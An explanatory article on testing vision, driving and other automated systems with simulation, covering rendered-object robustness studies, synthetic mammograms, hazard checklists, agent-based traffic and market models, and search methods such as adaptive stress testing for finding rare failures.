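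Alcorn and colleagues took 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, and rotated and moved them at random in front of a plain background. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier at the time, classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of poses. Every rendered test needs a control for the quality of its graphics. Here, the same network scored 83.2% on 36 ordinary views of each object, better than its 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so poor graphics cannot explain the failures.

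The 3% accuracy is not an estimate of performance on the road, where school buses are rarely upside down. The study may also understate the effect of light. For the median object, accuracy differed by only 2.29 percentage points between lighting conditions, but the network already failed on 97% of poses, so it had little room to get worse. To measure the effect of light, a tester should start from poses that the network handles well.

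The study also reports that AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, got 75.5% of the Inception-v3 poses wrong. This result is more informative, because it shows that the problem at least extended beyond one type of network and one training set.

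The researchers then retrained AlexNet with the difficult renders added to its training data. Its error on the 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. A retest therefore needs new 3D models, because a system can pass a repeated sweep by having learned the old ones.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether failures found in simulation also occurred in real photographs. They scanned a studio room and a set of household objects, then searched for scenes in simulation. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated these scenes with the real objects in the real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half the chosen scenes were failures, unrelated results would have agreed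 about 50% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated failures were real, but only for one classifier in one room. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are difficult to model.

*PUG* compared eleven networks on its ImageNet set and found no significant relationship between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy under changed conditions. All eleven scored lowest when the lighting changed, between 3.3% and 19.1%. These scores are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include results for the same objects in an ordinary setting, a control that Alcorn and colleagues did include.

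Another *PUG* set tests vision-language models in stages. A model has to identify the background, then the animal, and then the animal's position. If it fails only at the third stage, the tester knows that position is the difficulty. When the ten models had to choose between "left" and "right" for a single animal, they scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, no better than guessing.

### Newer models

All these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the method is still in use. *SynDORBench* (2026) uses the 3D program Blender to test large vision-language models on images of a person seen from different distances and angles in steadily worse light. It also includes images processed to look like those from a night-vision camera. Each scene contains only one person because people in a crowd hide one another, and the tester could not separate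 that effect from the effect of distance.

*BYO-Eval* compared eight vision-language models' predictions on real and synthetic images, using a sample of 80. The correlation was above 0.9 for six models. Rendered images can evidently replace photographs in tests of some current models, but the two exceptions suggest checking each model separately.

Camera angle is still a serious problem for some robots. *VistaBot* (2026) reports closed-loop tests in which researchers moved a simulated robot arm's camera through a range of angles. A control network called ACT succeeded on 80% of attempts with its usual view and 13% after a 45-degree shift, with a roughly proportional decline in between. A newer model, π0, which takes written instructions as well as images, scored only slightly better on a measure of how well performance survives a new view (0.33 against ACT's 0.24). When the researchers added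 a step that synthesises camera views, π0's score rose to 0.87 and ACT's to 0.67, which is further evidence that the change in viewpoint caused the failures.

Newer tests also divide the factors more finely. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for models like π0, separates "lighting" into the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows. It also treats the camera's distance, position and orientation separately. If a robot fails only when shadows are switched on, its team has a better idea of what to fix than if they know only that it fails in poor light.

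### Mammograms without patients

In medicine, simulation allows sweeps that would be unethical with people. To find out how radiation dose affects software that looks for breast cancer, a tester would ideally X-ray the same woman at five different doses. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, used digital breasts instead in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*. Their dataset is called M-SYNTH.

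The pipeline has two physical models. The first builds a breast out of fat and glandular tissue, inserts a tumour-like mass in half the cases and computes how the breast deforms when the machine compresses it. The second simulates a commercial Siemens scanner by following individual X-ray photons through the tissue to the detector. The researchers made 1,200 breasts, 300 for each of four breast densities. They varied the mass's radius (5, 7 or 9 mm), the mass's density (three values) and the radiation dose (from 20% to 100% of the recommended amount). The resulting set of about 45,000 images covers every combination except those in which the mass is too large for the breast. Simulating a single X-ray image took between 3 and 13 minutes, compared with one second for an image from a game engine.

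The researchers trained a neural network on some of the synthetic images and tested it on others. As they expected, it found large and dense masses more easily than small and faint ones, and in most cases it did worst in dense breasts, where radiologists also have difficulty. They then trained the network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the synthetic ones. Its scores were lower throughout but followed similar trends. This supports using such images to compare conditions, but the researchers say the results may not indicate absolute performance on patients.

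The evidence on dose is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, performance drops at lower doses, but according to its results section, the effect is minimal. Each setting had only 50 test images. The score is the chance that the software rates a random image with a mass above a random one without. If half the images contained a mass, a typical score of 0.8 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, which is too wide to reveal a small difference.

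The researchers varied dose on its own, but they varied density together with other factors. They made dense breasts smaller, as in the population, which also changed the compressed thickness and X-ray setting. Their comparison shows how the software performs on typical patients at each density, but it cannot show that density alone causes the difference. Testers often have to choose between isolating one factor and keeping the combination of factors realistic.

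### Hazards that nobody put in the scene file

Sizikova and colleagues inserted no microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, so software that misses all of them could still do well on M-SYNTH. Like the probing loop, a sweep tests only the hazards that someone has made into parameters. The scene file fixes any factor left out of the sweep at one value, often an easy one such as a perfectly clean lens, and the results hold only for that value.

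A partial remedy is to list the factors systematically. Chemical engineers do this with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which experts go through a plant part by part and ask how each quantity could deviate from its intended value. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied this procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed light from its source through the air to the objects, the camera and the algorithm, and defined a hazard as anything that causes information to be lost on the way. They divided this path into seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air. They applied 17 guide words, which are short prompts for imagining a deviation, to each parameter. The table shows some of these guide words, with invented applications to the cyclist detector.

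| Guide word | Example from the study | For the cyclist detector |
|---|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light at all | A matt black jacket |
| As well as | Two lights shine on the same object | A street lamp and a headlight |
| Part of | One object hides part of another | A van covers the rear wheel |
| Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction | Headlights behind the cyclist |
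| Temporal periodic | A light flickers at 50 Hz | A flickering bicycle lamp |

The procedure could have led a tester to the headlight failure before anyone had seen it. The 884 combinations of parameter and guide word produced a checklist of 947 entries, since some combinations suggested several hazards and others none. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. To use the checklist, a tester writes down the system's task and operating conditions, discards the entries that cannot arise there and rewrites the rest as concrete situations. Each remaining entry can then become a parameter in the scene file. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues applied a version of the checklist to five stereo-vision datasets and found that the frames with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. They also listed hazards that none of the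 datasets covered.

The checklist lists hazards without giving a range for each. Murschitz and colleagues took their ranges from the system's requirements and from observations of real flights. Their system detects other aircraft from a light plane, so they limited the tests to altitudes of 200 to 2,000 metres and speeds of 100 to 200 km/h, in daylight and without rain. They added six flying objects, from an Airbus to a flock of geese, six skies, three kinds of ground and six situations, such as a head-on approach. The sampling method spread the test cases evenly through these ranges so no large region went untested.

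The detector raised many false alarms over cities in the first renders. The researchers could not tell whether the detector was at fault or the images were too crisp, so they added atmospheric haze, and the number of false alarms fell. They recommend adjusting synthetic images in this way until the system behaves as it does on real ones. This is sensible, but testers then need real data that wasn't used for the tuning to confirm the simulator's predictions.

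The tests led to nine observations. The researchers count eight as verified, including several that they explained from how the detector works. For example, it missed the geese because it filters out small specks as noise, and it failed on a hot-air balloon because it treats anything that fills most of the image as background. Real footage supported about four of the nine, some only loosely. The best-supported observation was that the detector often missed slow objects in simulation. The researchers found the same failure with a hovering drone in their earlier recordings, in a stretch of video that nobody had labelled because it had seemed unimportant.

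Checklists and requirements reduce the number of forgotten hazards but don't show how many remain. CV-HAZOP had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), so the original experts had not thought of everything. Murschitz and colleagues report that they could not determine how many faults their own tests had missed. Real use sometimes reveals a missing hazard. If a system fails on the road and no setting of the scene file reproduces the failure, the scene file probably lacks a factor.

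## How do agent-based models produce rare situations?

A scene file describes a single moment. To test a whole car for ten seconds, a tester also needs to know what the other road users will do next. Scripting every movement by hand would limit the test to sequences somebody has already imagined. An agent-based model instead gives each road user rules of behaviour and computes the sequence from them.

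Every agent has a state, such as its position, speed and lane. The simulation advances in short steps, often a tenth of a second, and repeats the same operations at each one.

1. Each agent receives part of the scene as input. A simulated driver may know only the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and of the nearest vehicles in the next lane.
2. The agent's decision rule turns this input into an action, such as braking or changing lanes.
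3. The simulator applies all the actions together and computes everyone's new position and speed.
4. An oracle checks whether anything of interest has happened, such as a collision, and the next step begins.

The system under test replaces one agent, which makes the test closed-loop. A crash can occur even if none of the model's rules specifies one.

### A late lane change

The standard rule for following another vehicle is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration as

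$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in time $T$, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. In the example below, every driver has $v_0 = 30$ m/s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s².

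A van is following a lorry at 20 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 30 = 32 metres, and the formula gives zero acceleration at an actual gap of 35.7 metres, so the van settles there. The van's driver also follows a lane-changing rule and pulls out if the formula would otherwise require braking and the nearest vehicle behind in the other lane is at least 15 metres away.

The lorry now slows to 18 m/s for an exit. The van's desired gap grows to 46 metres, and the formula gives a braking rate of about 0.9 m/s². A car in the other lane is 20 metres behind, which satisfies the rule, so the van pulls out, even though it is doing 20 m/s and the car is doing 30.

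The car's desired gap jumps to 153 metres while its actual gap is 20, and the formula gives a braking rate of 59 m/s², about six times the acceleration of gravity. No tyre can provide that, so suppose the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s². If the van holds its speed, the car takes a little over a second to slow to 20 m/s and comes within 13.7 metres of the van, which is uncomfortable but safe. But human drivers take time to react. With a one-second delay, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before braking begins, and the car ends up less than 4 metres from the van, a distance it covers in a fifth of a second.

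The near-collision depended on the lorry's exit, the van driver's habit of checking distance but not speed, and the fast car's position at that moment. If the lorry had slowed three seconds earlier, the car would have been 50 metres back and nothing notable would have happened. A tester who varies the drivers and runs the model thousands of times will get such coincidences without scripting them.

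The example also shows how much depends on details that the modeller adds. Vehicles following the IDM alone almost cannot crash, because the term $(s^*/s)^2$ grows without limit as the gap closes, so the danger came from the braking limit and the delay. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) similarly criticizes traffic-safety research for often assuming that vehicles passing close together are more likely to crash, without explaining what turns a near-crash into a crash. It proposes simulating drivers' errors explicitly.

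### Replayed, rule-based, learned and adversarial traffic

The simplest way to obtain realistic traffic is to replay a recording, which contains no implausible drivers because everything in it happened. But Waymo's simulation contest page, *Sim Agents*, explains that replayed road users cannot respond when the tested car behaves differently from the car that made the recording.

In a hypothetical case, a recording shows a driver following 20 metres behind the test car, both at 20 m/s. New software detects a pedestrian sooner than the old software and brakes at 3 m/s². The replayed driver stays at 20 m/s and hits the test car 3.7 seconds later. This is a spurious failure, since a real driver would have braked. Replay can also hide a real failure. If the recorded driver slowed to let the old software merge, the replayed driver will slow for the new software too, however abruptly it merges.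 Replay is therefore most trustworthy for short tests in which the car stays close to its recorded path.

Rule-based agents, such as IDM drivers, respond to other traffic. They need little computation, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why a driver braked, but they lack variety. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) object in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that handcrafted rules miss the diversity of human driving. For example, an IDM driver never looks at a phone or misjudges a gap unless someone programs it to.

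Learned agents get their variety from recordings. In a common design, the simulator divides driving into a vocabulary of short movements, and a neural network predicts each road user's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 2,048 half-second movements. Small prediction errors accumulate, as they did for the steering networks in closed-loop tests.

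The recordings also omit some of the reasons for drivers' actions, because they come from sensors on a single car, which cannot detect everything that other drivers see. If a driver far ahead brakes for an obstacle beyond the sensors' range, the data show a car stopping for no apparent reason, and the network can learn to do the same. Wang and colleagues show a simulated car that slows down and stops in the middle of an empty lane.

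Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic rarely produce dangerous situations, but an adversarial agent is designed to cause them. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a network to drive the leading car on a motorway. Its reward increased as the car behind came closer. One of two neural networks drove the car behind, and each was meant to stay two seconds back. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward.

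In 100,000 runs of up to five minutes each, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the other network. The collisions exposed a fault in the imitation network, which accelerated to catch up whenever it was more than two seconds behind the car ahead, even if that car was braking. Earlier tests with hand-designed manoeuvres had run for ten hours per network without a collision, and had made the imitation network look safer.

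The comparison with ten hours of manual testing somewhat overstates the adversary's advantage. Even under the most favourable speed limits, it needed an average of 245 runs, or about 20 hours of simulated driving, to cause its first collision with the imitation network. Collisions became more frequent after that, and roughly 800 of its 2,500 runs under those limits ended in one, which provided plenty of material for diagnosing the fault.

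### Whose fault is the crash?

An adversary can always cause a crash by driving absurdly. Kuutti and colleagues mention an earlier one that approached the tested car from behind at high speed. We learn little about the tested car from such a crash, because no driver in front could easily avoid it. They put their own adversary in front and limited its acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s², so that each movement was possible for a real car. The whole sequence was less plausible in some runs, where the leading car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating towards it, and then braked as hard as it could.

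In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) reward the adversary for near misses and penalise it for collisions. They reason that the safer the tested car is, the more aggressively others can drive around it without a crash. They tested two IDM cars, one with a minimum gap of 10 metres and the other with 20. Adversaries trained against the more cautious car learned to brake harder in front of it, and none of the six adversaries in the car-following test caused a crash. This is a reasonable but easy check of the method, because the two cars differed only in their minimum gap and the researchers knew in advance which was safer.

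Another way to keep adversaries plausible is to restrict them to movements seen in real traffic. Maci, Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Generating and Explaining Corner Cases Using Learnt Probabilistic Lane Graphs*, turned highway recordings into a network of points a few metres apart, linked wherever a real vehicle had moved from one to the next. A simulated vehicle can't drive the wrong way down a lane if no recorded vehicle did. Reinforcement learning then changes the drivers' choices to produce crashes, such as one in which a vehicle cuts in sharply and a faster one hits it from behind. But the model counts a crash when two vehicles occupy the same point at once, which is too coarse to distinguish a collision from a very near miss.

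*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares real crashes with those generated by two adversarial methods, Strive and LD-scene. Drivers in reconstructions of real crashes braked harder as the impact approached, while the adversarial drivers in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. These generated crashes therefore test how a car copes with an attacker, although most people who crash are trying to avoid it.

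### How realistic are simulated drivers?

The most widely used measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene. Waymo uses those 32 versions to estimate how likely the simulator was to produce what actually happened, and scores it on that probability.

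If 24 of the 32 futures give a car about the speed that it really had at some moment, for example, the simulator gets roughly 0.75 for speed at that moment. The same calculation applies to ten measures, and the final score is their weighted average,

$$M = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the simulator's result on measure $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. According to Pei and colleagues, the 2025 rules give a weight of 0.25 each to collisions and to leaving the road. Distance to the nearest object and time to collision have 0.10 each. The other six, which include speed, acceleration and running red lights, have 0.05 each.

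*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) includes a table in which a simulator where everyone continues at constant velocity scores 0.3985 and the best system, Pei and colleagues' SMART-R1, scores 0.7855. The recorded future scores 0.8330, so the practical ceiling is well below 1, though this figure comes from a 2024 paper and may reflect slightly different scoring rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a long-established rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules.

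The leading systems now have very similar scores. Pei and colleagues list eight from the 2025 leaderboard, with scores between 0.7814 and 0.7858. Their own system came first by 0.0006. They had used the realism score as a reward in training, which raised the system's score on a sample of validation scenes, also by 0.0006. *RLFTSim* (2026) also uses the score as a training reward. The gains are too small to suggest that anyone has found a way to cheat, but the score is no longer an independent check of systems that train on it. Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page the leaderboards remain open.

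### Ordinary driving and the seconds before a crash

A high score shows that simulated traffic resembles ordinary traffic for eight seconds, but it shows much less about crashes. In a scene where nobody collided, a simulator that produces a collision in one of its 32 futures gets about 31/32, or 0.97, for collisions, and loses less than 0.01 from its total score. A simulator whose drivers crash once in 10,000 futures loses about 0.00003, and one whose drivers never crash under any circumstances loses nothing. The score therefore does not distinguish a simulator with a realistic crash rate from one in which crashes are impossible.

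Wang and colleagues measured how well three learned simulators reproduce ordinary and dangerous behaviour. The simulators matched the recorded speeds and distances between vehicles almost exactly, but 15% to 16% of their scenes contained a collision, compared with 5.2% of the recorded scenes. Even the recorded figure is too high to be a real crash rate, because cars do not collide in one of every twenty nine-second clips. It presumably reflects errors in the estimated size and position of vehicles, which alone would hide any realistic crash rate.

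The researchers then added a second network that steers the simulator away from unreasonable movements. For one simulator, CAT-K, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, but its realism score also fell, from 0.76 to 0.72, partly because copying the recording raises the score even when the recording doesn't include the cause of a movement. In the scene with the pointless stop, CAT-K scored 0.61 for stopping in the empty lane, while the corrected version scored 0.51 for driving on. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar conflict. A network trained to imitate people scored higher for realism than one trained mainly by driving against copies of itself (0.755 compared with 0.725), but it collided more often.

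Fewer collisions do not always make a simulation better for testing. Simulated drivers who stop for no reason cause spurious failures, but drivers who never make mistakes cause missed failures, because the tested car never has to survive the errors that real people make. Simulated drivers should make human mistakes about as often as humans do, but ordinary recordings contain too few serious mistakes to learn this from.

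Lu and colleagues ran into this shortage when they tried to build agents with adjustable caution. At first they gave safety labels only to road users close to danger, which excluded most of the data, and changing the caution setting had no measurable effect on safety. The setting began to work when they replaced the cut-off with a score that decreased gradually with distance from danger. An early version had also learned to meet requests for lower speed by making 76% of the agents stand still.

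### Laundered money

Outside driving, agent-based models are used for systems whose failures are hard to see even after they happen, such as software that looks for money laundering. A bank can label a transaction as laundering only if an investigator discovers it, so its data contain an unknown number of laundering transactions labeled "innocent".

A bank might have 1,000 laundering accounts, of which investigators have found 100. Detector A flags exactly those 100. Detector B flags 50 of them and 400 that nobody has found. According to the bank's labels, A is perfect, while B misses half the laundering accounts and is wrong about 89% of the accounts it flags. B has actually caught 450 laundering accounts and A only 100, but testing on the bank's own data could not reveal this.

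AMLSim, a simulator developed at IBM, generates examples of money laundering. Its agents are account holders who make ordinary payments, and some of them also follow known laundering schemes. In a fan-out, one account splits money among many others, and in a cycle, money returns to its starting point through several intermediaries. The simulator labels each laundering transaction correctly because it created it.

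*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, a later IBM generator. It simulates people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy supplies and repay loans, with a few criminals among them. The generator follows illicit money from its source through any number of transfers, so it can label transactions many steps away from the original crime. In its public datasets, about one transaction in 800 to one in 2,000 is laundering. The data also cover every bank in the simulated economy, whereas a real bank sees only its own side of a scheme.

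The rare event here is programmed into the simulation, unlike the near-collision on the motorway, so its frequency is a setting rather than a finding. A detector's score applies only to the programmed schemes. The detector may also learn some regularity of the simulator, such as unusually round amounts, that is absent from real laundering. Complete labels make it possible to measure what a detector misses in the simulated economy, but they do not show whether it would miss the same things at a real bank.

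### Markets and social platforms

Trading software raises the same problem as replayed traffic. A firm usually tests a strategy on historical prices, which formed without the firm's orders. A large sale would have pushed the price down, and other traders would have reacted.

ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) is a simulated stock exchange for testing trading strategies. Its agents send orders to a central exchange agent, which matches buyers with sellers, and each message arrives after a realistic delay. A tester can run the same simulated day with and without a strategy and attribute the difference to the strategy, which is impossible in a real market because a day cannot be rerun.

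A crash can emerge in an agent-based model without anyone programming it in. Suppose a fund's program sells a large block of shares and the price falls by 1%. Some agents have a rule to sell after any 1% fall, and their sales push the price down further. Others normally buy from anyone for a small profit but stop when prices move fast. With few buyers left, the price drops by 8% before long-term investors start buying, even though each rule is sensible for the trader who follows it. Few such crashes have happened in real markets, and the best known is the American "flash crash" of May 2010, so a test on historical prices may not include one.

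Facebook has simulated the users of its own platform. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes bots that run on the platform's real software but are kept separate from real people. Some of the bots play scammers and others play their potential victims. The simulation tests the platform itself, including the rules that limit who can contact whom. A scammer bot that learns by trial and error may find a route to its victims that no engineer thought of. Engineers can then try a countermeasure and see whether it blocks scammers without obstructing ordinary users.

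Records of past scams cover only those that people noticed, under the rules in force at the time. A company can't ethically expose real people to fraud to learn whether a new defence works. Running the simulation on the platform's real software removes one source of error, since a loophole in the simulation is probably a loophole on the platform. The behaviour of the simulated victims is less certain, because how often people fall for a scam depends on human judgement, which the bots only approximate.

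### Different rules with the same averages

The central objection to agent-based testing is that very different rules can fit the same data on ordinary behaviour but give different results for rare events. In the motorway example, a driver's reaction delay has no effect on the gap in steady traffic, where nothing changes, but strongly affects it after the van pulls out 20 metres ahead.

| Driver's reaction delay | Gap in steady traffic at 20 m/s | Closest approach after the van pulls out |
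|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35.7 m | 13.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 35.7 m | 8.8 m |
| 1 s | 35.7 m | 3.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 35.7 m | Collision at 16 km/h |

A modeller who had only average speeds and gaps could choose any row. Published crash rates can depend on such choices. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) simulated attentive and inattentive drivers and compared their crash rates with those from a study of 100 real cars. The paper warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, because they depend on its own choices about how aggressive the drivers are and what counts as a near-crash. Chen and colleagues found that calibrated driving models often get collision rates wrong, which suggests that the problem is common.

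One response is to calibrate the model at several levels at once. The reaction delay can't be worked out from steady gaps between cars, but it can be measured from recordings of how long individual drivers take to brake after the car in front does. The speed at which a wave of braking travels back through a queue is another check. A model that matches individual reactions, the movement of queues and the overall flow of traffic can be wrong in far fewer ways than one that matches only the flow. It can still be wrong about emergencies, when people may freeze or react faster than usual.

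Data from real crashes can narrow that gap. Peng and colleagues' method, CrashSim, looks up a real crash that resembles the scene and uses the timing of its driver's reactions to guide the simulated one. It reproduced braking before impact, and the mix of crash types, better than Strive and LD-scene did. Some of its agreement with real crashes is built in, because the crash data that guide it come from the same sources as the data it is compared against. Detailed crash records are also scarce, so the researchers use a small library of them for guidance instead of training a network on them.

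The other reply is to accept that nobody knows the right rule and test the system against several. Suppose the tested software drives the van. If it pulls out 20 metres ahead of the car, as in the table, whether the manoeuvre is safe depends on the disputed reaction delay, so the tester has to measure real delays. If it waits for a gap of 40 metres, the car stays more than 18 metres away even with the slowest-reacting driver in the table. The tester can then call the manoeuvre safe for the table's whole range of delays without knowing which one is right.

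*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) applies this idea to complete driving systems. It tests each system among IDM drivers, learned imitators and drivers trained by reinforcement learning, and it also makes aggressive and cautious versions of the simulated traffic. The aggressive drivers generally went faster and overtook more often, but in some scenes neither the aggressive nor the cautious drivers behaved as intended. A tester therefore has to check how the simulated drivers behaved before claiming that a system has passed a test in aggressive traffic.

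## How are failures found in a space too large to cover?

Before a search can begin, a tester has to define the situations it may try, for instance with a short program in Scenic. A pedestrian might start walking 0 to 5 seconds after the car sets off, 20 to 60 metres ahead, with a van parked at the kerb half the time. The program can also state requirements, such as that the pedestrian must be visible from the car at the start. To produce a scene, the software draws every random value and discards the result if it breaks a requirement. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes,

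$$p(x \mid R) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ satisfies } R]}{P(R)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of the draws, $R$ is the list of requirements and $P(R)$ is the share of draws that satisfy them.

Discarding scenes changes how often a feature appears in those that remain. Suppose a simulator puts a parked van in half its scenes, and scenes where the pedestrian isn't visible are discarded. Suppose also that the pedestrian is visible in every scene without a van, but in only one in five with a van. Of 100 scenes, 50 without a van and 10 with one remain, so the share with a van falls from half to a sixth. Neither share can be assumed to match real streets unless someone has counted parked vans.

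Even a space with few dimensions can be too large to test on a grid. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, use only four numbers to describe a cyclist at a junction, two for the starting position and two for the velocity. With 100 values of each, there are 100 million scenarios, and one computer would need more than 30 years to run them at ten seconds each. Disturbances during the run add many more numbers. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, test a system that stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground. They add errors to six sensor readings at 200 time steps, so each test consists of 1,200 numbers.

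### Scoring a pass

The search on the cyclist detector followed the detector's confidence. For a whole car approaching a pedestrian, a simple score is

$$s(x) = \min_t d(t) - m$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance between car and pedestrian at time $t$ and $m$ is a safety margin, here 1 metre. A negative score is a failure.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) explains why search fails without such a score. The simulated humanoid robot in the study fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The cross-entropy method, a standard algorithm, draws a batch of cases, keeps the worst and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. If the only possible results are "fell" and "stood", almost every batch consists entirely of passes, so there are no worst cases to keep. The researchers estimate that the method would need significantly more than 300,000 attempts, which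 is more than the robot's entire training took.

A score can also mislead, because a car that creeps past a pedestrian at 1.2 metres scores worse than one that passes at 2 metres and 80 km/h. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, trained classifiers that used distance, relative speed and time to collision to predict which close encounters would become crashes after a small change. Such measures narrow the search, but when the classifiers predicted a crash, they were right only 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the traffic situation.

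### Random, evolutionary and Bayesian search

The baseline is random sampling, which draws cases from the distribution and runs them. If a fraction $p$ of cases fail, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average. Random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose later cases, but it also isn't biased toward any one kind of failure.

Evolutionary search improves a population of cases. It might simulate 20 pedestrian scenarios, keep the five with the lowest scores and breed 15 new ones from them. Each new scenario combines values from two parents, perhaps the starting time from one and the walking speed from the other, with a small random change. If a late start and a fast walk each bring the pedestrian closer to the car, some offspring will have both. The algorithm repeats this until a score falls below zero. It needs many simulations, and the population tends to cluster around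 one failure.

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are too slow to run thousands of times. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and for every untried scenario the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is small near scenarios already tested. A common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. With $\kappa = 2$, a scenario with a predicted score of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 2. Another with a predicted score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 gets −1, so the algorithm runs that one, because it could still turn out to be a failure. If the result is a comfortable 5.5, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search moves elsewhere. The method works best with few parameters. In a space of 1,200 dimensions, almost every scenario is far from all the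 tested ones and the model has little to go on.

### Adaptive stress testing

These methods usually choose the whole scenario before the run starts. In adaptive stress testing, a learner chooses a disturbance at every step, such as an error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position. It learns from many runs by reinforcement learning. Versions of the reward differ in detail, but a common form is

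$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system fails} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $a_t$ is the disturbance and $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is how likely that disturbance is in real use. The distance $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large constants. The penalty pushes the learner towards failures. It is smaller for a near miss, which guides the learner before it has found any failure.

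The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure gets the highest reward. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An error of $e$ metres then reduces the reward by $e^2/2$, apart from a constant. If the car hits the pedestrian after either one error of 4 metres or ten errors of 1 metre each, the single error reduces the reward by 8 and the ten small ones reduce it by 5 in total. Training therefore steers the learner toward the ten small errors, which together are about 20 times as likely as the single large one.

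### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Uesato and colleagues had no graded score, so they used records of the agent's training, when it was only partly trained and failed often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Screening cases this way saves time because a prediction is much faster than a simulation.

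The predictor was tested on cars in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on the humanoid, where falling did. For the median of five driving agents, random testing needed 1,000 runs to find a failure, while testing guided by the predictor needed 5. For the humanoid, the figures were 110,000 and 33. The median speed-up in runs was 198 times for the cars and 3,100 times for the humanoid, or 27 and 61 times when measured in hours and including the time to train the predictor. Rerunning the humanoid's old failures took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, so the predictor had learned more than a list of past failures. One of the five humanoid agents passed all of these reruns but still failed in other situations.

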